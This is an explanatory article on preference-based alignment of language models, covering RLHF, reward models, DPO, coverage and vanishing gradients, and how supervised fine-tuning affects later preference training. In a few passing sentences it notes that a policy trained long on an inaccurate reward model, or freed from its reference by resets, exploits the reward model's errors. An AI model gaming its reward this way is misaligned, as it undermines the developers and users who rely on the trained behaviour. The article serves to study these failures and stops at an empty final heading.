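# What preference-based alignment takes from its starting model and from the people who supply the preferences

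## What is preference-based alignment, and what does it start from?

Preference-based alignment is a family of methods that train a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training on many such judgements makes the language model being trained more likely to write the kind of response that was preferred. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. Developers use comparisons for qualities that are hard to define by a rule, such as tact or helpfulness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add a practical reason in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians: people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

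Comparisons adjust a model that already writes text of some kind, and the kind matters.

### What a base model does with an instruction

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. During pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text before it. Given a passage, the finished model extends it one token at a time with whatever is likely to come next in that kind of text.

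Suppose the passage is "Suggest a name for a bakery next to a railway station." A base model might continue with "Suggest a name for a florist. Suggest a name for a dog-grooming van," because a line like that could well come from a list of writing exercises. This is a good continuation of the page, but it doesn't answer the request. An assistant model would reply with something like "The Platform Loaf".

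*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the objective of predicting the next token on a web page from that of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model can do well on the first while doing badly on the second.

Real outputs show the same gap. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, Lambert (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, replied to the same prompt with two sentences about Bush and his terms of office. One prompt is weak evidence, but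 here the base model already produced the fact, and the later training changed what came after it.

Users can make a base model act somewhat more like an assistant by giving it a prompt that contains a few worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time. Their annotators (the people who judge responses for a preference dataset) preferred the fully trained assistant's outputs to plain GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt about 71% of the time.

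### The standard training sequence

The assistant in that comparison was InstructGPT, and its training sequence became standard. Earlier projects had already used human comparisons to train models that summarise text, and InstructGPT applied the same ideas to instructions in general. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the InstructGPT models became the default on the company's programming interface in January 2022. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

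After pretraining comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses to instructions. The training task is still next-token prediction, but the data now consist only of instructions with good responses. Developers usually leave the instruction out of the loss, so that the model learns to write answers rather than more questions. InstructGPT's SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI had to ask its annotators to write the first of them, because people using plain GPT-3 seldom submitted prompts that looked like instructions.

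The SFT model then writes several responses to each prompt in a new set, and annotators rank them. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair of responses from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many models. The user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and advises the user to check a recent source. The annotator chose GPT-4's response. The label doesn't show whether the annotator preferred it for the correct name, the fuller sentence or the caution, and only a large number of other pairs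 could separate these three reasons.

Next, developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. They usually take the SFT model and replace its final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number as the score. Training raises the score for chosen responses and lowers it for rejected ones.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the SFT model writes responses to prompts that have no human labels (31,000 of them for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each response, and an algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the model in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term that here means the model viewed as a distribution over responses to a prompt. The starting policy is the one from which preference training begins.

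The SFT model comes first in this sequence, and the later steps also depend on it. It generates most of the responses that the annotators compare, it provides the reward model's initial weights, and it is the fixed reference for the penalty described below, which measures how far the model being trained has moved from it. A weakness in the SFT model can therefore affect the final model in several ways.

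Training recipes have grown since 2022. Tülu 3, as Lambert describes it, used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The newest recipes use far more computing power for that kind of reinforcement learning, so preference training is now one stage among several. Supervised fine-tuning still comes first. Lambert calls it a prerequisite for RLHF and reports that modern models trained with RLHF always go through it.

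### The mathematics

In the formulas below, *x* is a prompt and *y* a response. The reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to turn paired comparisons into scores. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

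Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward, a number for how good the response is, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, annotators are equally likely to prefer either one. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Annotators can therefore be inconsistent when two responses are close in quality and nearly unanimous when one is clearly better. Adding ten to every reward changes no probability, because only the difference between rewards matters, so a reward is meaningful only relative to that of another response to the same prompt.

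Nobody observes the rewards, so developers estimate them by adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y<sub>w</sub>*) − *r*(*x*, *y<sub>l</sub>*)), summed over all pairs, where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the chosen response and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one. A pair adds about 0.13 to this loss if the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, and about 2.13 if it is 2 lower.

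The reinforcement learning stage then looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the model writes. In the second, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference policy, a frozen model that is usually a copy of the starting policy. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference. Each response that the trained model writes has a ratio, its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference, and the divergence is the average logarithm of these ratios. If a response has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference, the logarithm is log 10, or about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty for that response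 is 0.23 units of reward. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is an estimate that is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from that text can get high scores for bad responses. Without the penalty, the policy also tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

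Their own contribution, direct preference optimisation (DPO), reaches the same objective by a shortcut. For any given reward, the policy that maximises the objective is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Rafailov and colleagues ran this relation backwards. A policy and its reference together imply a reward for every response, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. Putting the log ratios where the rewards stood turns the reward model's loss into a loss on the language model itself:

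$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each fraction measures how much more likely a response is under the model being trained than under the reference. The loss falls when the chosen response's fraction rises relative to the rejected one's, and the pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on its parameter updates. The loss has no separate penalty for moving away from the reference because the division by π<sub>ref</sub> already provides that restraint, as the derivation in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows.

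The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further. Lambert reports that this often happens in practice.

DPO needs no reward model and no sampling of responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Lambert reads later comparisons as putting reinforcement learning slightly ahead, but developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler. Both are forms of preference optimisation, which covers any training that raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

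### The reference policy and the judgements

The choice between these algorithms may get more attention than it deserves. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a web chapter of his textbook, Lambert considers the many DPO variants and concludes that the initial model and the data matter far more than the choice of variant. In the formulas, the initial model is π<sub>ref</sub>, and the data is the set of pairs over which the losses are averaged. The developer supplies both, and both derivations hold even if the model and data are poor.

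A base model can technically serve as the reference policy, π<sub>ref</sub>, because every language model assigns some probability to every response. At the first step of DPO, the trained model and the reference are normally identical, so all the ratios equal 1 and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. This is true whether the model is an excellent assistant or answers requests with more requests, so the initial loss is no guide to the model's quality. The starting model still matters, because the penalty holds the trained model near its reference and reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses that the model writes. Much therefore depends on coverage, which is how readily a policy produces the best responses when sampled.

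When a preference dataset came without the SFT model that had written its responses, Rafailov and colleagues first trained a reference model on the chosen responses, which is supervised fine-tuning. They said they did this to bring the reference model closer to the source of the data, and did not claim that preference training fails without this step. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much of an assistant's ability the starting model must already have.

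Each entry in the dataset contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, but does not identify the person who chose. The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) does not depend on that person either. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism. Annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. If two of them mark the same pair in opposite ways because they want different things from an answer, the Bradley-Terry model treats the conflict as if one person had been inconsistent. The same mathematics applies whoever supplies the preferences, but the trained model's behaviour may depend on who they are. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to broader human values.

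## Why does the starting policy limit what preferences can teach?

Even with a perfect reward model and as much training as needed, the result still depends on where the model started, because the exact solution to the reinforcement learning objective includes the reference policy as a factor.

### The solution of the objective

Take a single prompt *x*. Both terms of the objective are averages over the responses that π writes. Since *r* equals β log *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, the two terms combine into one:

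$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right gives a value for every response, but these values don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, *Z*(*x*), turns them into a probability distribution:

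$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective is then β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the divergence of π from π\*. Training cannot change *Z*(*x*), and the divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the solution. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) contains this derivation. *EXACT* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, the usual tool for maximising under a constraint, and proves that π\* is the only solution for any β above zero.

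*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is also a generalised form of Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> in place of the evidence. Just as no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero, a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero however large its reward.

Responses that start above zero still carry their starting odds with them. For two responses *a* and *b*,

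$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)} \; e^{(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta}$$

When β is 1, raising a response's reward by 1 relative to another's multiplies its odds against that response by about 2.7. A response that starts out a tenth as likely as another needs a reward 2.3 higher to become equally likely.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: poor, passable and best. The starting model nearly always writes the poor one. The table shows the formula's results for this model at two values of β, and then for a model that SFT has already improved.

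| Response | Reward | Start | Trained, β = 1 | Trained, β = 0.5 | Start after SFT | Trained after SFT, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 90.0% | 75.7% | 44.2% | 80.0% | 26.0% |
| Passable | 1 | 9.9% | 22.6% | 35.9% | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| Best | 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 19.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% |

With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of the best response over the poor one by *e*<sup>3</sup>, or about 20. The odds were 900 to 1 against the best response before training and are about 45 to 1 against it afterward. This is the exact optimum for this β and reference, so further training with them would not improve the odds.

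A smaller β lets the reward count for more. At about 0.35, the model without SFT would write the best response two-thirds of the time, roughly matching the model with SFT. But a lower β also gives less protection against the reward model's errors, whereas the SFT model reaches that figure with the full penalty still in place. (The numbers are invented, and so is the assumption that SFT lifts the best response from 0.1% to 10%.)

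The solution also assumes that training can find out which responses have high rewards, which requires those responses to be generated first. Suppose a developer samples 64 responses to this prompt. Before SFT, the chance that none of them is the best one is 0.999<sup>64</sup>, or about 94%. After SFT, it is 0.9<sup>64</sup>, or about 0.1%. If the best response is never sampled, annotators cannot choose it and the reward model never scores it.

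### Measuring coverage

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, turn coverage into a number:

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(Y^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

Here *Y*\*<sub>*x*</sub> is the set of responses that earn the highest possible reward for prompt *x*. The definition uses a set because any one long response is improbable, even from an excellent model, and many wordings may be equally good. The fraction is the expected number of attempts the policy needs to write one of them, and *C* averages this over prompts. A smaller *C* means better coverage. In the worked example, *C* is 1,000 before SFT and 10 after.

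A few hard prompts can dominate the average. If a model writes a best response half the time on 99 prompts and once in 1,000 attempts on the hundredth, its *C* is about 12, although it needs only about two attempts on most prompts.

Coverage determines how well Best-of-N sampling works. This method involves no training: the model writes *N* responses, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. It fails only when none of the *N* is a best response, so

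$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(1 - \pi(Y^*_x \mid x))^N\big] \;\le\; \frac{C_\pi}{N}$$

The inequality holds because (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> is at most *e*<sup>−*Np*</sup>, which is always less than 1/(*Np*). The bound is loose for a single prompt. With *C* at 10 and *N* at 64, it guarantees a failure rate below 16%, while the true rate in the example is 0.1%. It is useful because it holds for any mixture of easy and hard prompts. To guarantee a failure rate of at most ε, a developer needs about *C*/ε responses per prompt, so the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the coverage value *C*, and a hundredfold difference in one produces the same difference in the other.

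### How training can destroy good coverage

Best-of-N always samples from the starting policy. In reinforcement learning the policy changes as it learns, and its coverage changes too.

Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, work out how a small change in each parameter would affect the average reward, then move the parameters in the direction that raises it. The simplest such method is REINFORCE. Imagine a policy in which every response has one parameter of its own, a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Without a penalty, REINFORCE changes the logit of response *y* in proportion to

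$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\big)$$

where *r̄* is the policy's current average reward. The first factor is there because the policy learns about a response only as often as it writes it.

In the worked example before SFT, the average reward is about 0.1. The passable response gets a push of 0.099 × 0.898, or 0.089, while the best response gets 0.001 × 2.898, or 0.003. The push on the passable response is therefore about thirty times as strong. Logits matter only relative to one another, so the best response can lose probability even while its logit rises. If REINFORCE takes small steps from this start, the probability of the best response climbs from 0.1% to about 0.17%, then falls below 0.02% as the passable response takes over. The average reward rises the whole time. The best response begins to recover only when the poor response has almost disappeared. From the SFT start, the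 best response gets the strongest push from the first step, at 0.26 against 0.06 for the passable response.

This example had poor coverage to begin with, but Huang and colleagues prove that the problem can also occur when the starting policy has good coverage. They construct a case with one prompt and a separate logit for each response. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of one in six, so *C* is 6. A runner-up has a starting probability of one in three and a reward of 1 − 3ε, where ε is now the shortfall in average reward that the developer is willing to accept. About 1/ε worthless responses share the remaining half of the probability. REINFORCE uses exact gradients here, so sampling noise has no effect.

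Even so, at one stage of training the probability of the best response falls to the order of *e*<sup>−1/(4√ε)</sup>, while average reward rises at every step. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. The number of steps REINFORCE needs to settle within ε of the maximum also grows exponentially. With ε at 0.0001, the probability of the best response falls from one in six to less than one in ten billion. Best-of-N with 64 samples from the starting policy would have missed that response less than once in 100,000 tries.

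If the penalty for leaving the reference is strong enough to prevent this, it also keeps the policy away from the maximum. In this construction, a policy can settle within ε of the maximum only if β is below about 2.2ε, and a penalty that weak has little effect until the collapse has already happened.

It is uncertain how much this matters outside the construction. The size of the collapse depends on how much precision the developer demands. With ε at 0.001, *C* rises from 6 to somewhere between about 390 and 8,100, which is bad but far from astronomical. The loss in reward is also small, because the stalled policy mostly produces the runner-up, whose reward is only 3ε below the best. Huang and colleagues expect collapse in practice because their example is so simple, but they do not demonstrate it in a language model. They do prove that good initial coverage and rising reward are not enough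 to guarantee fast learning.

### Resetting the reference policy

Their remedy is to replace the reference from time to time with the most recent policy. Training then proceeds in rounds, each with a strong penalty for departing from the policy that began the round. If every round reaches its exact solution, the policy after *t* rounds satisfies

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

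where π<sub>ref</sub> is the original reference. This is the earlier solution with β/*t* in place of β. In the worked example, three rounds at β = 1 take the best response from 0.1% to 1.7%, then 19.8%, then 74%. A single run with β at one third has the same destination. The advantage of the rounds is the route: a strong penalty keeps each policy near the last one, so the best response is never squeezed out along the way.

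Huang and colleagues prove that the rounds need not be exact. If each one comes close enough to its target, then on most prompts every intermediate policy produces a best response at least half as often as the original did. A simplified version of PPO with resets is guaranteed to succeed after a number of gradient steps proportional to *C*, whereas REINFORCE needed exponentially many in the constructed case. They also simulated a modified version of that case, with a runner-up reward of 0.8. REINFORCE took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99 with a fixed reference, 2,911 with a reset every 100 steps, and 520 with a reset every 10 steps.

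Some developers used resets before this theory existed. Huang and colleagues list as examples DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and ProRL, a recipe for long reinforcement learning runs. The theory's guarantees cover a simpler kind of model, in which training adjusts only a final layer over fixed features and treats each response as a single unit.

They also assume that the reward is correct. With a reward model trained on human judgements, resets have a drawback. By the formula, the penalty for leaving the original model is effectively only β/*t* after *t* rounds, so the policy can drift into text that the reward model scores wrongly. Resets solve an optimisation problem, but they may make errors in the preference data matter more.

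### When all the responses score alike

REINFORCE samples responses from the model and raises or lowers each one's probability according to how far its reward is above or below the average. If all the responses the model is likely to write have nearly the same reward, these differences are close to zero and the policy hardly changes. This happens whether the responses are all terrible or all mediocre.

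Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove this for language models in general. For a single prompt, the length of the gradient (the vector of changes that the prompt calls for) obeys

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]\big\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\, \cdot \mathrm{STD}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

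θ is the model's parameters, *L* is the length of the response in tokens, γ measures how sensitive the model's logits are to its parameters, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own responses. If the standard deviation falls to an eighth of its value, the bound falls to a quarter. PPO has the same weakness.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not have this limit, because each training example supplies a response that the model would otherwise have to generate itself. In the worked example, one step of SFT on the best response pushes its logit by 1 − 0.001, or 0.999. This is more than 300 times the push of 0.003 from REINFORCE.

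Razin and colleagues looked for the problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base. They sampled ten responses to each input to estimate the spread of rewards. On three of the datasets, including NarrativeQA (answering questions about a passage) and ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence), many inputs had a low average reward and almost no spread. The pretrained model often just continued the input text, and all such continuations score about equally badly.

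Reinforcement learning achieved little on these inputs. Across NarrativeQA's training inputs, the initial spread correlated with the size of the change in reward at 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for SFT. SFT changed rewards about as readily on inputs with little spread as on the rest.

Another possible explanation for this result is that PPO may have failed to sample the good responses among the enormous number a language model can give. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. They pretrained each model to spread its probability over several labels, then rewarded a single correct label, which for some inputs was not among the pretrained ones. Reinforcement learning did well when the correct label was among them but made very slow progress when it was not, even with exact gradients.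 SFT quickly reached the maximum reward in both cases.

They then tried the obvious remedies on NarrativeQA. Reinforcement learning alone reached an average test reward of 0.116. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output raised this to 0.118 at best, and most settings made it worse. Running SFT first raised it to 0.544. Even when SFT used only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the training steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT.

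That last result suggests that SFT helps partly by getting the model to attempt the task at all, so that its attempts vary in quality and receive different rewards. However, the experiments used small models and took their rewards from task metrics or existing classifiers rather than from reward models trained on human feedback.

### The reward model's share of the problem

Whether responses get similar scores depends on the reward model as well as the policy. Developers usually rate reward models by accuracy, the proportion of pairs ranked in the right order, which does not measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores three responses 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02 may rank them perfectly and still give the policy almost nothing to learn from.

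*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes training time at least proportional to *V*<sup>−1/3</sup>, where *V* is the variance of the reward under the starting policy, averaged over prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the true quality of the responses as well as to the reward model's scores, and it holds however accurate the reward model is. In a simplified setting, the paper also shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but strongly favours a good response. Even then, the time within which training is guaranteed to succeed grows in inverse proportion to the starting probability of that response.

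The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open base model, after SFT. A strong existing reward model replaced human judgement, and its scores were treated as the truth. Five reward models were trained on different data, and another was built to rank every pair of responses correctly but shrink the gaps between their scores. All were then put on the same scale. The compressed model was 100% accurate and had a variance of 0.111. The trained model with the highest variance had 0.630 but was only 66% accurate on the policy's own responses. Training with the compressed model raised true quality much more slowly. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with some of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward.

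After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative figure is partly due to the experiment's design, which included a perfectly accurate reward model deliberately made hard to learn from. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, because a policy that trains long enough on an inaccurate reward model begins to exploit its errors, and true quality levels off or declines.

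Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy, so a reward model that works well for one starting policy may work badly for another. Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models and several starting models from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true quality differed between starting models. A developer therefore cannot rely on a single leaderboard to choose a reward model. Similarly, a set of preference judgements that clearly separates one model's responses may barely distinguish between another's.

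Best-of-N sampling does not have this problem because it uses only the reward model's ranking. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal for this method, even if its scores are almost identical.

### What is impossible and what is only slow

A language model gives every response some probability, so training could in principle reach any of them. The rule that zero stays zero is a limiting case, since real models give some responses a probability near zero, but never exactly zero.

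More computing power cannot raise the ceiling set by β, such as the 1.7% in the worked example. The developer can raise it only by changing the objective, through a smaller β, a better reference or larger differences in reward. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that for a class of methods that includes RLHF, the solution can reach the highest possible win rate (the share of comparisons a model wins against a given opponent) as the penalty shrinks to zero.

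Vanishing gradients and coverage collapse slow training without changing the solution it is heading toward. For a simple linear model, Razin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the time reinforcement learning needs to learn the correct answer grows at least as fast as 1/STD<sup>2</sup>, while the time SFT needs grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/STD. If the standard deviation is 0.01, these are 10,000 and about 5, ignoring constant factors. Developers typically run reinforcement learning for only a few passes through the prompts, so in practice the model won't learn a response that would take thousands of times longer.

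Some evidence suggests that slowness is the more common problem. Zhang and Ranganath compared methods that optimise win rate and found that how well the optimisation succeeded predicted performance better than the design choices that change the solution. However, they compared training methods, not starting models.

Developers can partly check whether the starting model is the limit by sampling from it. If Best-of-N regularly finds good responses that the trained model rarely produces, the starting model had the ability, and either the penalty or the optimisation is keeping the trained model from using it. If thousands of samples contain nothing good, more of the same training is unlikely to help, and the developer needs to supply good responses from another source.

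## What happens when the starting model cannot yet follow instructions?

A model that does badly on a task may be able to do it but not present what it knows as an answer. It may also lack the skill, or it may have learned from incorrect examples. Preference training could fail in any of these cases, and each would need a different remedy.

Most direct tests on base models have used DPO, which trains on a dataset that already contains good responses. If DPO also fails on a base model, sampling too few good responses cannot be the whole explanation.

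### Dividing a budget between examples and preferences

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how best to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and preference data. They did more than 1,000 training runs on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 base models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Each run used between 100 and 20,000 examples, of which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% were for SFT. At 0%, they applied DPO directly to the base model.

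They trained and tested each model on one task at a time. For Reddit post summaries and general helpfulness, they used GPT-4o to compare the model's responses with reference responses. They tested instruction following with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions chosen so that a program can check whether the model followed them, and mathematics with GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems.

Raghavendra and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, the best mixtures usually contained more preference data than SFT data. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT. Preference data was also cheaper to produce. At GPT-4o's prices, a mathematics preference example cost about $0.0011, compared with $0.0023 for an SFT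 example. Under most of the price ratios they tried, spending more on preferences was worthwhile once the model had received some SFT.

Without SFT, the results were much worse. Applying DPO directly to the base model brought little or no improvement to the smaller models on any task. With enough data, the larger ones improved at summarising and instruction following, but they made only modest progress in mathematics. SFT improved models of every size.

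Raghavendra and colleagues then looked for the smallest amount of SFT that would help. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 10,000 examples in total, of which 1,000, 100 or none were for SFT. In mathematics, they reported that using 10% or less of the examples for SFT raised scores on benchmarks such as GSM8k by 15 to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually. The pattern was similar with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from responses labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. Neither method generates new responses during training, so these results do not show how PPO would have performed from the same starting model.

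### What the base model learned from 10,000 preference pairs

Raghavendra and colleagues read the models' responses to 50 random GSM8k problems to find out what had gone wrong. They recorded whether the answer was correct, whether the response contained any multi-step reasoning, and whether it followed the exact layout requested in the prompt, which was numbered steps followed by the final number alone on a line. They did not check whether the reasoning was valid.

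The base model often answered with a word or phrase, even though it was instructed to give steps. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it attempted more reasoning, but it did not learn the exact layout and its accuracy hardly improved. Its responses averaged 568 characters, up from 289 before training and well above the training data's average of 457. After SFT on 1,000 examples followed by DPO on 9,000 pairs, responses averaged 446 characters.

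In one problem, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered "$200" without showing any work. After DPO alone, it numbered its steps, made a false start and wrote the same line five times. The model trained on 1,000 SFT examples set out its work perfectly but subtracted the $5 and answered $94. After further training on 9,000 preference pairs, that model got the right answer. Raghavendra and colleagues chose this problem as an illustration, so it cannot establish that the pairs corrected the arithmetic.

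They conclude that the step-by-step layout was too far from the base model's usual output, and that DPO penalises such a large departure. If so, weakening the penalty by lowering β should help. They lowered β from 0.1 in runs on the base model with 1,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, and mathematics scores rose slightly. The small gain suggests that the penalty was only part of the problem.

The source of the preference pairs may also partly explain the result. The responses came from a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that had already received SFT on 1,000 mathematics examples, and GPT-4o scored them for correctness and layout. The pairs were therefore close to on-policy data (responses written by the model being trained) for a Llama model with similar SFT, but off-policy for the base model. This means the comparison changed both the starting model and how closely the data matched that model's own responses.

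Pairs of this kind also give DPO little direct training signal for the layout. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. If the chosen and rejected responses both open with "Step 1:", those tokens add the same amount to each side of the DPO loss and cancel. Even ten thousand such pairs would not directly train the model to begin that way, whereas SFT trains it to produce every token of the example. Most of the responses probably did share the opening, since they came from a model trained to use it. In the boots problem, the DPO-only model numbered its steps "1:" and "2:" but left out the word "Step". This explanation fits the result, though Raghavendra and colleagues did not test it.

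The DPO runs also used a tenth of the SFT learning rate. A lower rate is common for DPO, but it limits how much a given number of preference pairs can change a model.

### Missing format or missing skill?

A thousand worked solutions can teach a model that already does arithmetic to write out its steps, but they are unlikely to teach arithmetic to a model that can't do it. The quick gains in Llama 3.1 8B therefore more plausibly came from learning to write out steps than from learning arithmetic. For models of about this size, the evidence mainly shows that they fail to produce the right format.

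In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci (2026) compared COALA, their method for training a small network on top of a frozen language model, with DPO from starting models with and without SFT. They report that DPO needed an SFT start to be effective, and that DPO alone often failed to surpass a large model trained only with SFT. However, the paper gives no scores for the DPO runs that skipped SFT, so the size of the difference is unknown.

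It does print two responses from a Llama 3.1 8B base model that had received DPO without SFT. Asked what glucose does in the body, the model gave an organised and accurate answer. The other prompt was the opening of a film review for the model to continue, "After watching the film, I felt". It wrote "It's wonderful that I felt moved by the film!", which mixes the reviewer's voice with that of an assistant congratulating the reviewer. Both responses were fluent, but the second did not keep to one kind of text.

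Much smaller models have a different problem. Feng and Pilanci also trained DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). On MT-Bench, where a language model marks responses out of ten, these two scored between 1.2 and 1.7 after SFT, and between 1.0 and 1.6 after SFT followed by DPO. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 3.5 and 7.9 after the same SFT, depending on the dataset. SFT had shown the small models what an answer looks like, but they still could not write a good one, and training on preferences did not give them that ability. The scores rest on only twenty questions, and DPO also lowered some of the larger models' scores, so the small models' low scores are more informative than the changes after DPO.

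For models between these sizes, the cause is harder to identify. The 1-billion-parameter Llama gained little from DPO on any task but improved with SFT. Demonstrations can improve both format and skill, so this result fits either explanation. Raghavendra and colleagues note that even for the larger models, the best mixture of SFT and preference data was only modestly better at mathematics than SFT alone.

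### What the DPO loss rewards

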